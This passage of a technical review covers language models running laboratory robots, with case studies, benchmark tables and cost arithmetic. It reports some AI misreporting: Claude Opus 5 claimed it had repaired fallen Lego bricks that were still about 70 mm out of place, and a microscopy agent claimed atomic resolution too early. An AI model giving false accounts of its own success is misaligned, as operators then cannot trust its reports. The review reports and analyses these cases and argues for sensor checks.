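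Water in a clear tip is almost invisible from the side, a serious limitation because many laboratory reagents are colourless. The last row shows that consulting the language model more often does not always help. After dispensing, a tip that was never filled looks the same as one that emptied properly, and Claude tended to treat the transfer as successful. The statistical model did better because it also used the image of the tip in transit, when it should have been full.

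The statistical model is not reliable enough to stop the robot by itself. In a separate test on recorded images, it caught 23 of 36 planted failures but also flagged 6 of 10 normal wells. It found only 1 of 6 air bubbles.

A better camera position might help. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a robot that holds each filled tip in front of a matte-black panel while a fixed industrial camera takes a picture. This adds less than three seconds per aspiration, and the image model's accuracy is close to 100 per cent. That result is not directly comparable with Setty and colleagues', because this system inspects the tip at one moment, while they had to judge the whole transfer.

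Larger objects are easier to inspect. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether a mobile robot has placed racks and plates properly. Training a small vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) on pictures from a set of 540 raised its overall accuracy from 42.9 to 97.9 per cent. The model reports whether the rack is in place, which way it has shifted and whether the robot can fix it. If the rack has only slid sideways, ordinary code makes the arm push it slightly, and the model checks again. If the rack has rotated, the robot stops and calls a person.

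In 200 further tests, in which people moved racks and plates by hand, LIRA was right 195 times. The robot never misplaced anything during the trials, so Zhou and colleagues could demonstrate the corrective pushes only on errors they had created. They give no success rate for correction.

In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured error correction in a simulated chemistry laboratory. They first asked vision-language models whether a robot had made a mistake in a series of images. GPT-5.4 was right 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. A smaller model that the researchers trained on simulated failures was right 91 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms.

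When the trained model supervised a robot and suggested corrections, the success rate rose by 4 to 16 percentage points, depending on the task and the robot's control software. The largest gain was in pouring, from 32 to 48 per cent. Each task had only 25 attempts, so a gain of 4 points is one extra success. More than half of the pours still failed, which suggests that there were other problems besides detecting mistakes.

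### Diagnosing what no sensor shows

The most detailed study of diagnosis on a real instrument is *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip across a surface and measures a tiny current between them, which can reveal the positions of individual atoms. The tip must first be in good condition. Operators reshape it with voltage pulses or by touching it to the surface. They can't see the atoms at its end or predict what a pulse will do, so they take another image and judge the tip from that.

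Cheng and colleagues' harness, quailbot, gives a model four tools, one each to read a setting, change it, change it gradually and perform a named action. Before the run, a person lists the permitted operations and the measurements linked to each. After every change, the harness takes the linked measurements and returns them with the result, so the check doesn't depend on the model requesting it. The harness also records any measurement that fails.

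The researchers then trained the model as an apprentice. The model recorded what it learned in a memory file and a set of reusable procedures, which it loaded when needed, and its neural network was not retrained. At first it had to ask permission for each action. The operator taught it to reshape a tip and to distinguish dirt on the surface from a fault in the tip, and corrected it along the way. In its final supervised run, for example, the model increased a setting gradually when it should have changed it in one step, which made each contact with the surface far longer than planned. The model succeeded in that run but needed two messages from the operator.

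In two later runs, the model received only a starting prompt. The researchers had damaged the first tip on purpose, and the model restored it in 71 minutes. It withdrew the tip when a partial scan showed a bump ahead, and moved to a new area when a spot that should have been clean was dirty. In the second run, with a different tip, Claude Opus 5 took 116 minutes. The first of two identical pulses made the tip worse, and the second sharpened it. A human expert checked the final images from both runs and confirmed the tips were ready for use.

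The model did less well when something was wrong that it had not learned about:

| Hidden problem | The model's explanation | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The operator had bent the tip | A second point on the tip was carrying current | The model stopped, and a human expert also failed to get a good image |
| The motor that moves the tip had jammed | The tip had moved off the crystal onto the glue around it | The operator disclosed the jam and raised the motor's voltage, and the model finished the task |
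| There was no clean surface within reach | The tip needed replacing or reshaping | The operator rotated the sample by hand, and the model finished in 29 minutes |

In each case, the model detected a problem but attributed it to a cause familiar from its training. With the bent tip, it also claimed too early that the image showed individual atoms, and the operator rejected the claim. With the jammed motor, it ordered longer movements when progress stalled. It later concluded that it could not work out the tip's position from the number of steps it had ordered. After the operator intervened, the researchers found that 6,000 steps had moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres in the intended direction.

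Not all of these failures count against the model. The expert couldn't rescue the bent tip either, and the readings may not have been enough to identify the bend. The microscope's software had no control for rotating the sample, and the researchers had disabled the voltage setting for safety. Both restrictions would also have applied to a fixed program.

Telling a model about a fault helped only if the model was capable enough to use the information. In its successful run, Claude Opus 5 was told at the start that the motor was jammed, and it made four short moves, checking the position after each. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, received the same prompt but ordered moves of up to 3,000 steps and failed.

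### Deciding whether to repeat a step

The difference between ordered and actual movement also matters for something as simple as a pump. Suppose a model requests 0.50 mL of titrant and no reply arrives before the time limit. The pump may never have moved, or it may have delivered everything before the connection failed, or it may have stalled partway. The flask would then contain:

| What the pump did | Volume if the model retries | Volume if the model moves on |
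|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 mL | 0 mL |
| Delivered 0.50 mL, but the reply was lost | 1.00 mL | 0.50 mL |
| Delivered 0.20 mL, then stalled | 0.70 mL | 0.20 mL |

The error message is the same in all three cases, so better reasoning about the message can't settle the question. The model needs fresh evidence from the bench. With a balance under the flask, which read 152.30 g before the command, the harness could enforce this procedure (the numbers are illustrative, and 1 mL of titrant weighs 1 g):

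```
1  cancel the command and confirm that the pump has stopped
2  wait for the balance to settle, then read it
3  added = reading minus 152.30 g, converted to mL
4  if added is 0.50 mL:   log the step as done
   if added is less:      find the cause, then add the difference
   if added is more:      mark the sample as overdosed
   if it is unclear:      stop and ask the operator
```

The first line is easy to forget. If the command is still waiting in the pump's queue, the balance will show no change, the model will send the command again, and the pump will carry out both. The harness's record of volumes can't replace the balance, because that record only reflects the commands.

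Programmers know this problem, because a payment or an email can also go through without a confirmation. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests agents on such tasks and gives some of them written rules. Under these rules, an agent must not assume that a timeout means failure, and must check for an effect before repeating an action. If a result takes time to appear, as new posts do on one of the platforms, the agent must wait before concluding that nothing happened. It must never repeat an irreversible action without confirmation that the first attempt had no effect.

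Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a heater to 40 °C is idempotent, but adding 0.50 mL is not. For operations that aren't idempotent, software often attaches a unique key to each request, and the receiver ignores any request that repeats a key. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this and other safeguards by deliberately interrupting an agent's actions and replaying them. With all the safeguards on, none of 200 actions took effect twice, compared with 117 of 200 in each of the simpler set-ups.

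Xu also switched off the safeguard that compares the agent's records with the actual state of the outside system. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where a crash followed a completed action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. A pump controller that ignored commands with repeated keys would likewise prevent a double dose without showing whether the flask had received the first one. It would also record only that the plunger had moved, so a dose lost to a clogged or leaking tube could count as delivered.

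Rules about retries are better placed in the harness than left to the model's judgement. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a small program that checks whether an action has already succeeded before allowing a retry, which improved reliability without any change to the model. A model's own decision can depend on an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the options. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), when the rules for looking up an earlier attempt were vague, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often if "retry" was listed first. These studies all used software tasks, so they support the logic of checking before a retry but give no error rates for a real pump.

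A designer can often avoid the problem by expressing a step as a target instead of an amount. "Dispense until the balance reads 152.80 g" is safe to repeat after a lost reply, as long as the balance works. The robotic arm in *LabApprentice* pours water this way.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a self-driving laboratory run by an agent, in which the platform recovers automatically from device errors it recognises. If an unexpected fault ends an experiment, the software restarts the campaign automatically, within set limits, unless the same fault would recur, as with an impossible recipe. But if the controlling process itself crashes, the software puts the robot into an error state when it starts up again, because its last record may no longer match the state of the bench.

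### A simulated biology laboratory with planted faults

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tests whether models can manage this whole process. One of its 11 groups of tasks takes place in an automated biology laboratory, which is simulated despite the paper's emphasis on physical environments. The model must complete a drug-screening experiment by pipetting, diluting, mixing, incubating and measuring. The simulator hides the true contents of each container and introduces faults such as missing supplies, blocked camera views, delays and operations that only partly work.

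The model requests one operation at a time. Before carrying it out, the harness checks the volumes, the state of the pipette tip, the risk of contamination, the order in which the model uses the devices, and whether the model's last observation is recent enough. If an operation has an uncertain or partial effect, the model has to look again and correct its picture of the laboratory before retrying. Dai and colleagues ran the models in several general-purpose harnesses, with these scores out of 100:

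| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 72.3 | – | – |
| Codex CLI | – | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| Pi | 82.2 | 81.4 | 59.0 |
| Hermes | 77.9 | 85.2 | – |
| Factory Droid | 69.4 | 68.0 | – |

Two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, each scored about 71 in Codex CLI. The harness mattered about as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score varied by 17 points between harnesses. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, had the lowest score in the table. Each combination of model and harness had only 10 to 30 test cases, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

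The score is a weighted total of several measures, so a score of 85 does not mean that 85 per cent of the experiments succeeded. Getting the right liquids into the right wells counts for 30 per cent, checking the state of the laboratory by camera for 20, and recovery from faults for only 15. The rest depends on efficiency, safety and correct commands. A model that never recovered from a fault could still score 85, and the main results don't show recovery separately.

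Dai and colleagues do report recovery for another task, in which simulated robot arms assemble Lego bricks that can slip and fall. GPT-6 recovered fully from these accidents in four of ten cases and Claude Opus 5 in five of ten. Sometimes a model identified the accident but repaired it poorly. In one case, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had fixed the problem when the supporting bricks were still about 70 mm out of place. It then planned to put the next brick where the support used to be. A harness should therefore check a model's report of success against a sensor, just as it would check a report from a pump.

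### When the damage can't be undone

Models are most useful for recovery where a failed attempt does no harm. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) gives an example from data analysis. A laboratory that grows thin films had measured 203 spectra, and its standard software failed to extract a value from 20 of them. The agent adjusted the analysis settings within fixed limits and recovered 16. For the other four, it returned no value because it could not get a reliable one. It could retry as often as the limits allowed because its attempts did not change the original spectra.

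Mistakes with a microscope tip are harder to correct, but another pulse can often repair a bad tip, so trial and error still works. An overshot titration, though, usually needs a new portion of the sample.

Some faults cause damage before a model can respond. Setty and colleagues' monitor takes about 9.5 seconds to recognise a failed transfer and send a pause command, and the OT-2 stops about 13 seconds after the failure, when it reaches the next suitable point in the protocol. That is soon enough if the robot changes tips after every well, but if it uses the same tip for several wells, it may already have contaminated the next well. For a reaction that can overheat within seconds, a temperature limit in ordinary code is much safer than a model.

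False alarms also do more harm when the response can't be undone. In one of Setty and colleagues' runs with water, Claude reported a failure in a normal well and paused the robot, which caused a short delay. If the system had responded by repeating the transfer, the same mistake would have put a double dose into a good well.

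## Designs that combine the two

Hybrid automation keeps some of a language model's ability to respond to surprises, but restricts when and how the model can act. Some designs call the model only between runs. Others check its instructions against the current state of the lab before carrying them out. A model can also work out a procedure once on the bench, and the laboratory can then save it as an ordinary program.

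### Revising the plan between runs

The simplest hybrid keeps the protocol fixed during each run and has the model revise it afterwards, based on the results. Leonov and colleagues' Chemputer experiments followed this pattern, with an optimisation algorithm making the revisions. A language model can also propose changes that nobody had listed, such as a new reagent. But it can respond to a clogged pump or a bad batch only after the run, when the sample may be gone.

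The fixed part can also be smaller than a whole protocol. According to Xu and colleagues, a language model writes the plan in ORGANA, a 2025 robotic chemistry assistant, and the robot carries it out using skills that experts designed. The model doesn't have to program the robot's movements, which removes one source of error. However, somebody has to write a skill for each new kind of movement, and ORGANA doesn't save the code it writes for reuse in later tasks.

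### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, tried the between-run design on a much larger scale. Ginkgo runs a cloud laboratory, where robots carry out experiments that scientists submit over the internet. Smith, Wong and colleagues used GPT-5 and this laboratory to make a protein more cheaply (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, February 2026).

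The method, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins without growing living cells. Researchers break cells open and mix the contents, called the lysate, with chemical building blocks, salts, a source of energy and DNA that encodes the protein. The ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to predict. GPT-5 had to minimise the cost of the ingredients per gram of a green fluorescent protein, a common test case because its glow is easy to measure.

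In each round, GPT-5 designed a batch of 384-well plates. Each plate held 78 recipes with four wells each, plus controls and samples of known concentration. Software checked the designs and converted the valid ones into protocols for Catalyst, Ginkgo's controller. The robots mixed 20 µL in each well, usually kept the plate at 30 °C for 20 hours, and measured the fluorescence. GPT-5 had no part in the run, so each plate was a compiled protocol. Afterward, GPT-5 received the protein concentrations, wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next round.

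| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 started without examples or earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Some of the extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | Internet access, a computer with analysis software, the paper describing the benchmark, more data about each run, a new DNA template and a better lysate |
| 4 | 62 | Results from round 3 |
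| 5 | 128 | A rubric for grading GPT-5's designs |

The six rounds used 480 plates and tested 29,527 recipes. For the whole six-month project, Smith and colleagues report over 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, which gave almost 150,000 measurements.

The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 for the best published recipe, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. The new recipe also produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

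Only part of the saving came from GPT-5's choices. By the paper's figures, the new mixture costs about 23 per cent less per litre than the benchmark, mostly because it contains less lysate and DNA, which account for over 90 per cent of the benchmark's cost. The standard protocol put the same amounts of both into every well, so GPT-5 doesn't seem to have made that part of the saving. GPT-5 contributed by finding mixtures that produced more protein from less lysate, although people had also improved the lysate.

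The comparison also depends on the container. Both prices are for reactions that researchers ran by hand in 2 mL tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. The $422 recipe produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' 384-well plates, little more than the estimated 0.25 for the benchmark. Another of GPT-5's recipes produced 0.72 grams per litre in the plates and cost $430 per gram in tubes. The benchmark's figures come from the Stanford paper, and differences between the two laboratories' lysates could explain part of the gap.

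### What the schema let through

The check on GPT-5's designs used Pydantic, a Python library that tests whether data have the right structure and values. Ginkgo's staff wrote a schema with rules at three levels:

| Level | What the schema checked |
|---|---|
| Plate | Format, layout, columns reserved for standards, and the number and position of controls |
| Sample | Number of wells for each recipe |
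| Reagents | Availability and permitted volumes |

Some designs failed these checks, so Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 generate twice as many as they needed. They also tried to pick the best of the valid designs. In the first three rounds, another language model reviewed each design, acting as a senior scientist. In round 5, they graded GPT-5's reasoning with a rubric written by experts. Neither method clearly helped. The best recipes in the early rounds came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs also fell in rounds 3 and 4, when designs weren't scored.

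The researchers found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, so the wells received more than 20 µL. Joy Jiao of OpenAI described what was probably the same incident in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, saying that GPT-5 had included so many reagents that it specified a negative volume of water. Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem but ran the experiment anyway at a slightly larger volume. The team then added a rule to the schema to prevent a repeat.

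The other flaw was that GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Only two of the ingredients it was supposed to add, glucose and ribose, reached the wells, and the reactions made no protein. The design had passed the schema, presumably because each volume was acceptable on its own. A rule that every recipe must contain the building blocks of RNA would have caught the error, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

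Smith and colleagues use the two plates to argue that hallucinations were rare, at less than 1 per cent. That figure applies to GPT-5 and the schema together, because it excludes the designs that the schema rejected. It also includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

Ginkgo's staff wrote all of the robots' protocols, because the researchers wanted GPT-5 to explore recipes instead of debugging robot code. Like Choi and colleagues' fixed rules for pipetting, this division of work prevents many errors, but it also limits the search. GPT-5 could change the ingredients but not how the robots mixed them.

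The model also could not intervene to save a plate during a run. From round 3, it received records of liquid-handling errors and the actual incubation times, which sometimes reached 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. It could use these to judge whether to trust a result.

### Who did what

People chose the scientific problem, set the limits, prepared the reagents, and loaded and unloaded the robots. They also fixed problems that GPT-5 found in the data. GPT-5 wrote in its notebook entries for round 0 that the variation between supposedly identical wells was over 40 per cent on some plates. Ginkgo's staff tested the liquids by hand, diluted some of them so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids from forming. The median variation then fell to 17 per cent.

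GPT-5 suggested over 20 new reagents, and the staff bought those that were commercially available. Several ended up in the best recipes. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale, so nobody tested them.

*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) points out that the biggest improvement came in round 3, when the team changed many things at once. GPT-5 got access to the internet, analysis tools and the paper it was trying to beat, while the staff introduced the new DNA template and lysate. The results don't show how much each change contributed. Jewett told *Nature* that the winning recipe was "broadly similar" to the one from Stanford, and that it was hard to know how much the published work had helped GPT-5. But Jewett also called the result "a pretty big deal" in *Scientific American*.

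Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo and co-author of the study, agreed that people had set the direction and the limits. Asked about the Stanford paper, Shetty told Buntz that GPT-5 had anticipated its main idea before seeing it, which was to replace some expensive building blocks of RNA, called NTPs, with cheaper versions called NMPs. GPT-5 had also suggested potassium phosphate and ribose, two other important ingredients in the Stanford recipe.

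This is good evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful chemistry, but it doesn't show how much of the 40 per cent was due to the model. A fairer test would give GPT-5 and a conventional optimisation algorithm the same reagents, lysate and number of plates.

The price also applies to only one protein. Smith and colleagues tried one of their top recipes on 12 others. Six were visible in a standard gel test, and a second test detected nine. They conclude that some proteins may need their own recipes. OpenAI likewise acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that nobody has yet shown that the results carry over to other proteins and cell-free systems. It adds that the project needed human oversight to improve the protocols and handle the reagents.

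### Checking the laboratory again during a run

Ginkgo's schema checked a design before the robots started. Some conditions can change after that. For example, another experiment may be using a heater when the protocol needs it. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that repeats the relevant checks during the run.

A scientist or an AI agent writes a declarative specification, which describes the desired experiment without giving the low-level commands. The idea comes from cloud computing, where engineers declare which servers they want and software works out how to set them up. In slightly simplified form, three operations might look like this:

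```
valve.set:            destination 5
pump_2.dispense:      flow rate 4, volume 0.7
palmsens4.configure:  frequency 20,000 to 592,000, 10 readings
```

The last line sets up a potentiostat, an instrument that applies a voltage and measures the current. Each device's driver supplies the low-level commands. A compiler identifies which operations depend on others and adds steps such as connecting to the instruments and disconnecting from them at the end.

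Before the run, the compiler checks the order of operations, the settings and whether the devices can do what the specification requires. During the run, the software keeps a central record of the lab state and checks it before each step. For example, it carries out a request to heat something to 80 °C only if the heater is free, can safely reach that temperature and has a valid calibration. If a device fails, the software can pause, abort or try to recover, and it compares its log with the lab state before deciding whether to retry.

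The calibration check addresses a fault that a fixed program would usually miss. An incubator with a faulty sensor may display 37 °C when the real temperature is different, and report no error. If the specification requires a recent calibration, the software can prevent the run from starting without one. The check still depends on somebody recording the calibration correctly. Some safety conditions, such as whether a centrifuge's rotor is sealed, also have to be recorded correctly by a person, because the centrifuge may be unable to report them.

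A declarative specification can also resolve ambiguities in the protocol. "Incubate for 24 hours" could mean 24 hours from the command or from when the temperature settles. One incubator manual recommends allowing at least two hours for settling, so the difference can matter. Yang and colleagues want specifications to state such conditions, so that an experiment means the same thing on another laboratory's equipment.

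They tried the system in Clio, an automated battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. Clio prepares liquid electrolytes, the solutions that carry charge inside a battery, and measures their properties. Its original scripts mixed the steps of the experiment with the code that controlled each device, so even leaving out a measurement meant changing the core software.

For the test, Yang and colleagues measured the conductivity of lithium sulfate solutions at 25 °C and six concentrations from 0.43 to 2.58 moles per kilogram. The pump moved each solution from its vial, the valve directed the flow, and the potentiostat took the measurement. The software kept the potentiostat from measuring before the liquid arrived. Conductivity was highest at 2.15 moles per kilogram, and the results agreed with earlier work.

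The old scripts would also have measured density and viscosity, which this experiment did not need. Leaving these measurements out of the new specification saved time and materials, but Yang and colleagues do not say how much. The test shows that the specification can run on real instruments. It does not show that the safety checks work, because the researchers did not describe any deliberate faults and wrote the specification themselves instead of leaving it to an AI agent.

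To respond to something that no rule covers, an agent would have to receive the observation, revise the specification and submit it for new checks.

### VERID and the false hit

VERID, a Google framework, combines such checks with an agent that revises its own experiments. *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, a Google Research blog post from October 2026, describes agents that design molecules, test them using laboratory robots and learn from the results. The researchers report finding proteins that bind strongly to cancer targets.

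According to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, VERID builds and updates a digital twin of the workbench. The twin tracks the position of the robot arm, the volume and type of liquid in the wells, and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending a command, the software checks that the tip won't hit anything, that there is liquid to draw up, and that the container is the right one. If the agent changes its plan after seeing a result, the software must check the equipment and samples again. VERID also keeps video and a log of the robot's actions so that researchers can trace what happened.

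These checks can't show whether the agent has interpreted a result correctly. In one experiment, the agent was looking for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, and concluded that it had found a better one. A control then showed that the molecule did not recognise myoglobin. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

A common control for this kind of test is to repeat the measurement without the target protein. If the signal stays the same, the molecule is probably sticking to something else, such as the surface of the well. A digital twin would not detect this, because it can happen even when the robot dispenses every liquid correctly. Ginkgo's schema required controls on every plate, and a similar rule would protect a binding experiment if an agent left them out.

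张 reports that Google considers VERID a research prototype. Scientists still review the molecules' sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots. The myoglobin result is encouraging because the agent changed its approach when the evidence went against it, but one example doesn't show how reliably agents do this.

### Turning a successful attempt into a script

If a laboratory will repeat an experiment many times, there is little point in having a model work it out from scratch each time. The model can first write code and test it on the instruments, as in interpreted automation. Once the code works, the laboratory can save it, check it and run it as a compiled protocol.

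In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (2025) did this with ChatGPT, using models from the GPT-4 era. They wanted to make a camera with a single light detector by controlling a motorised stage and an electrical meter together. The stage moves the sample a short distance and stops, the meter records the current from the detector, and the stage moves on. Plotting the readings by position gives an image.

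The researchers asked ChatGPT to write the code in small pieces and stop after each one. They ran each piece on the real equipment, told ChatGPT whether it had worked, and asked for the next piece only when it had. They call this STEP, for "Segment, Test, Evaluate, Proceed". The stage used an unusual command format, so they added information from the manufacturer's documentation to the prompts.

The finished script ran without ChatGPT. With small changes to the equipment, Xie and colleagues used the same code to map how a light detector responds at different points on its surface. The map had 24,000 steps (200 by 120). Calling a model at each step would have been slow and added nothing, because the stage and the meter did the same thing every time.

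They then built an agent on GPT-4.1 that tested its own scripts. It wrote a script for the meter, ran it, and used the output or error messages to improve it until the script could measure the current through a light-sensitive resistor over a range of voltages.

This method helps researchers with little programming experience, and reusing the saved script avoids the cost and variation of further model calls. Most of the risk is in the early drafts. If a draft sets the wrong voltage, the test that reveals the mistake may also damage the sample. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend testing the code in an isolated environment under human supervision. They showed that the method can work but did not measure how often it does.

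### LabApprentice's store of programs

In LabApprentice, Xu and colleagues took this further by having an agent reuse its code in new experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 controls the robotic arm in each run, and its only memory of earlier sessions is a folder called the skill store, which contains programs, written instructions, notes and measured positions of equipment. The agent reads the folder at the start of each session, writes any programs that are still missing, and saves anything useful before it finishes. Nobody shows the robot how to move, and the model's neural network stays the same.

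The researchers gave the agent five tasks: pour water to a target weight, heat and reweigh a beaker, divide water between two dishes, calibrate two moulds for measuring conductivity, and make and measure a conductive gel. They repeated the first four tasks with different targets or the equipment in different places. To test whether the store caused any improvement, they also ran one version of each of these four tasks with an empty store.

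The times below are in minutes. They include the model's reasoning and programming and the arm's movements, but not fixed waits such as heating.

| Task | First run | Last run | Version chosen for comparison, with the store | Same version, with an empty store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 21 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Heat a beaker | 25 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Divide water | 48 | 22 | 22 | 79 |
| Calibrate moulds | 20 | 15 | 15 | Stopped after the agent cracked a mould |

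At least 84 per cent of the time saved in each task came from less reasoning and programming. The arm still had to make its movements, which limits how much faster the runs can become. Reusing programs also improved the results in the dividing task, where the fifth run met all three criteria and the run with an empty store met only one.

The calibration task required a potentiostat, for which the agent had no code. The agent read the manufacturer's help files and an example script, wrote a program for the instrument, and completed its first measurement after 14.5 minutes. With this program in the store, the next two runs completed their first measurements after 6.4 and 8.0 minutes.

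Later tasks also built on earlier ones. To make the gel, the agent used 13 of the 14 stored programs, including those for pouring, turning the hot plate's knob and running the potentiostat. The agent's two gels came from the same mixture but had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre. A gel that the researchers made by hand from the same recipe measured 0.71. All three values are within the range in the literature.

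The agent still chose which program from the store to run next and checked what had happened, so the experiment as a whole was not a compiled protocol. At one point, the agent treated the gripper as holding the lid of a mould, but the camera images showed the lid on the bench. It picked the lid up again and tested its grip before moving on. A fixed sequence of the same programs would have continued with an empty gripper unless someone had added a check for the lid.

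A person can read a stored program before the robot uses it again. Xu and colleagues reviewed the store between runs and corrected some of the notes and written instructions, but did not change any programs. When the agent requested help, an operator connected cables, cleaned up and checked the bench. The agent waited about 21 minutes for this help during the gel experiment.

The evidence that the store saves time is promising but limited. The researchers ran each condition only once, always did the empty-store run last, and used one bench, one operator and one model. Other groups have reported similar gains. Xu and colleagues cite WetRobo, whose agent took 2 hours and 40 minutes to open an incubator door the first time and 3.5 minutes the next time. They also cite LabEvolver, which used experience from earlier attempts to halve the number of reagent additions needed to adjust a solution.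 In LabEvolver, though, people designed the skills and the agent only tuned the skills' settings.

Stored programs can also contain numbers that become wrong when conditions change. In the fifth run of the dividing task, the agent switched to stopping pours 1.2 g early instead of 0.8 g. A program that always used 0.8 g could then have poured about 0.4 g too much, close to the permitted error of 0.5 g. LabApprentice stores each program with a note of what the agent tested it on, and the agent still weighs the dish after each pour.

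## Speed, cost and repeatability

LabApprentice worked faster once it had stored programs to reuse, because the model had less to reason about and write. Compiled automation goes further by removing the model from the run. Simple formulas can show how much time and money this saves, and how errors add up in each approach. The inputs marked as illustrative are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy to follow.

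### Delay

Interpreted automation adds at least one model call to each step, so the added time grows with the number of steps. For example, if a run has 200 steps and each step adds one 5-second call, the run takes 1,000 seconds longer, or about 17 minutes.

Five seconds is a realistic time for a model to make a short decision. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) timed an agent on everyday app tasks such as moving an alarm. It typically needed about ten model calls and 46 seconds per task, or just under five seconds per call, including the time the apps took to respond. A model that reasons at length or writes code needs much longer. In Xu and colleagues' fastest run, which involved pouring 25 g of water, the arm moved for about two and a half minutes, while reasoning and programming took just over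 six minutes.

The delay hardly matters if the experiment is slow. Ginkgo's protein plates usually incubated for 20 hours, so an extra 17 minutes would have added only 1.4 per cent to that time. The model can also do some of its reasoning while a reaction runs.

On a shared robot, the added delay of interpreted runs reduces the number of experiments. If a compiled run takes 40 minutes (illustrative), the robot can complete 12 in an eight-hour day. If an interpreted run takes 57 minutes, the robot can complete only eight.

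The delay can also change the result. Suppose a robot starts an enzyme reaction in each of 96 wells, with a 5-second model call before each one. The last reaction then starts almost eight minutes after the first, so a single reading of the plate compares reactions that have run for different lengths of time. A robot running a fixed program also takes time to move between wells, but the interval is short and nearly constant, so a scientist can correct for it.

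Model response times vary more than those of compiled programs. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on software tasks that required choosing a function and filling in its inputs. A compiled program typically took 4.5 milliseconds, with a variation of about 10 milliseconds. A direct model call took about 2 seconds and varied by more than 1 second.

### Token cost

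Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In an interpreted run, the harness usually sends the whole history again at every step. If each step adds k tokens, the model reads k tokens at the first step, 2k at the second and nk at the last. The total is:

```
k + 2k + 3k + ... + nk  =  k × n(n + 1) / 2
```

In an illustrative run of 200 steps, each adding 500 tokens to the history, a model that rereads the full history at every step reads about 10 million tokens in total, although the final history is only 100,000 tokens long. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the run costs about $50. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost. This estimate leaves out the model's replies and the fixed instructions, and camera images can add many more tokens per step.

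Caching lowers the price of rereading because the provider stores the input that has not changed since the last call and charges less for it. If, for illustration, cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the $50 run costs about $5.50. García-Carrasco and colleagues measured a similar saving, an elevenfold reduction in their agent's cost. The number of tokens still grows with the square of the number of steps, so caching only delays the point at which very long runs become expensive.

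If the harness summarises older steps to keep the history at 20,000 tokens, the 200-step run reads about 3.6 million tokens in total, and each further step adds a constant amount. Writing the summaries costs money, and because they change the history, it no longer matches the provider's stored copy, so the next call costs more. Some harnesses summarise only when the history is very long. In the experiments described in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Codex did so only near 272,000 tokens, so it would never have summarised the illustrative run.

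Sending larger blocks reduces the cost more effectively. If the model requests ten steps at a time and receives all ten results together, the same run needs 20 calls instead of 200. The model reads about 1 million tokens, and the delay falls from 17 minutes to less than two. However, the model can't react to any result until the whole block has finished.

Interpreted runs are also harder to budget for, because nobody knows in advance how many steps the model will take. *Less Is More* (2026) compares an agent loop with a more restricted method on requests to a software-analysis chatbot. The loop used eight times as many tokens on average, and its token use varied 14-fold between tasks. It was also less accurate, but this may not hold for current models, which are far ahead of the Qwen 72B model tested.

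Xu and colleagues' model fees show what an agent costs on a real bench:

| Task | With stored programs | With an empty store |
|---|---|---|
| Pour 30 g of water | $2.68 | $8.52 |
| Heat a beaker | $7.64 | $10.98 |
| Divide water between two dishes | $5.59 | $31.00 |

The long gel experiment cost $36.21. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* wrote a protocol for weighing a vial in 71 seconds for $0.20, and all ten attempts were correct. The two are only loosely comparable, because that agent could use ready-made tasks for its equipment, while Xu and colleagues' agent had to work out how to move a robotic arm.

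### When compiling pays for itself

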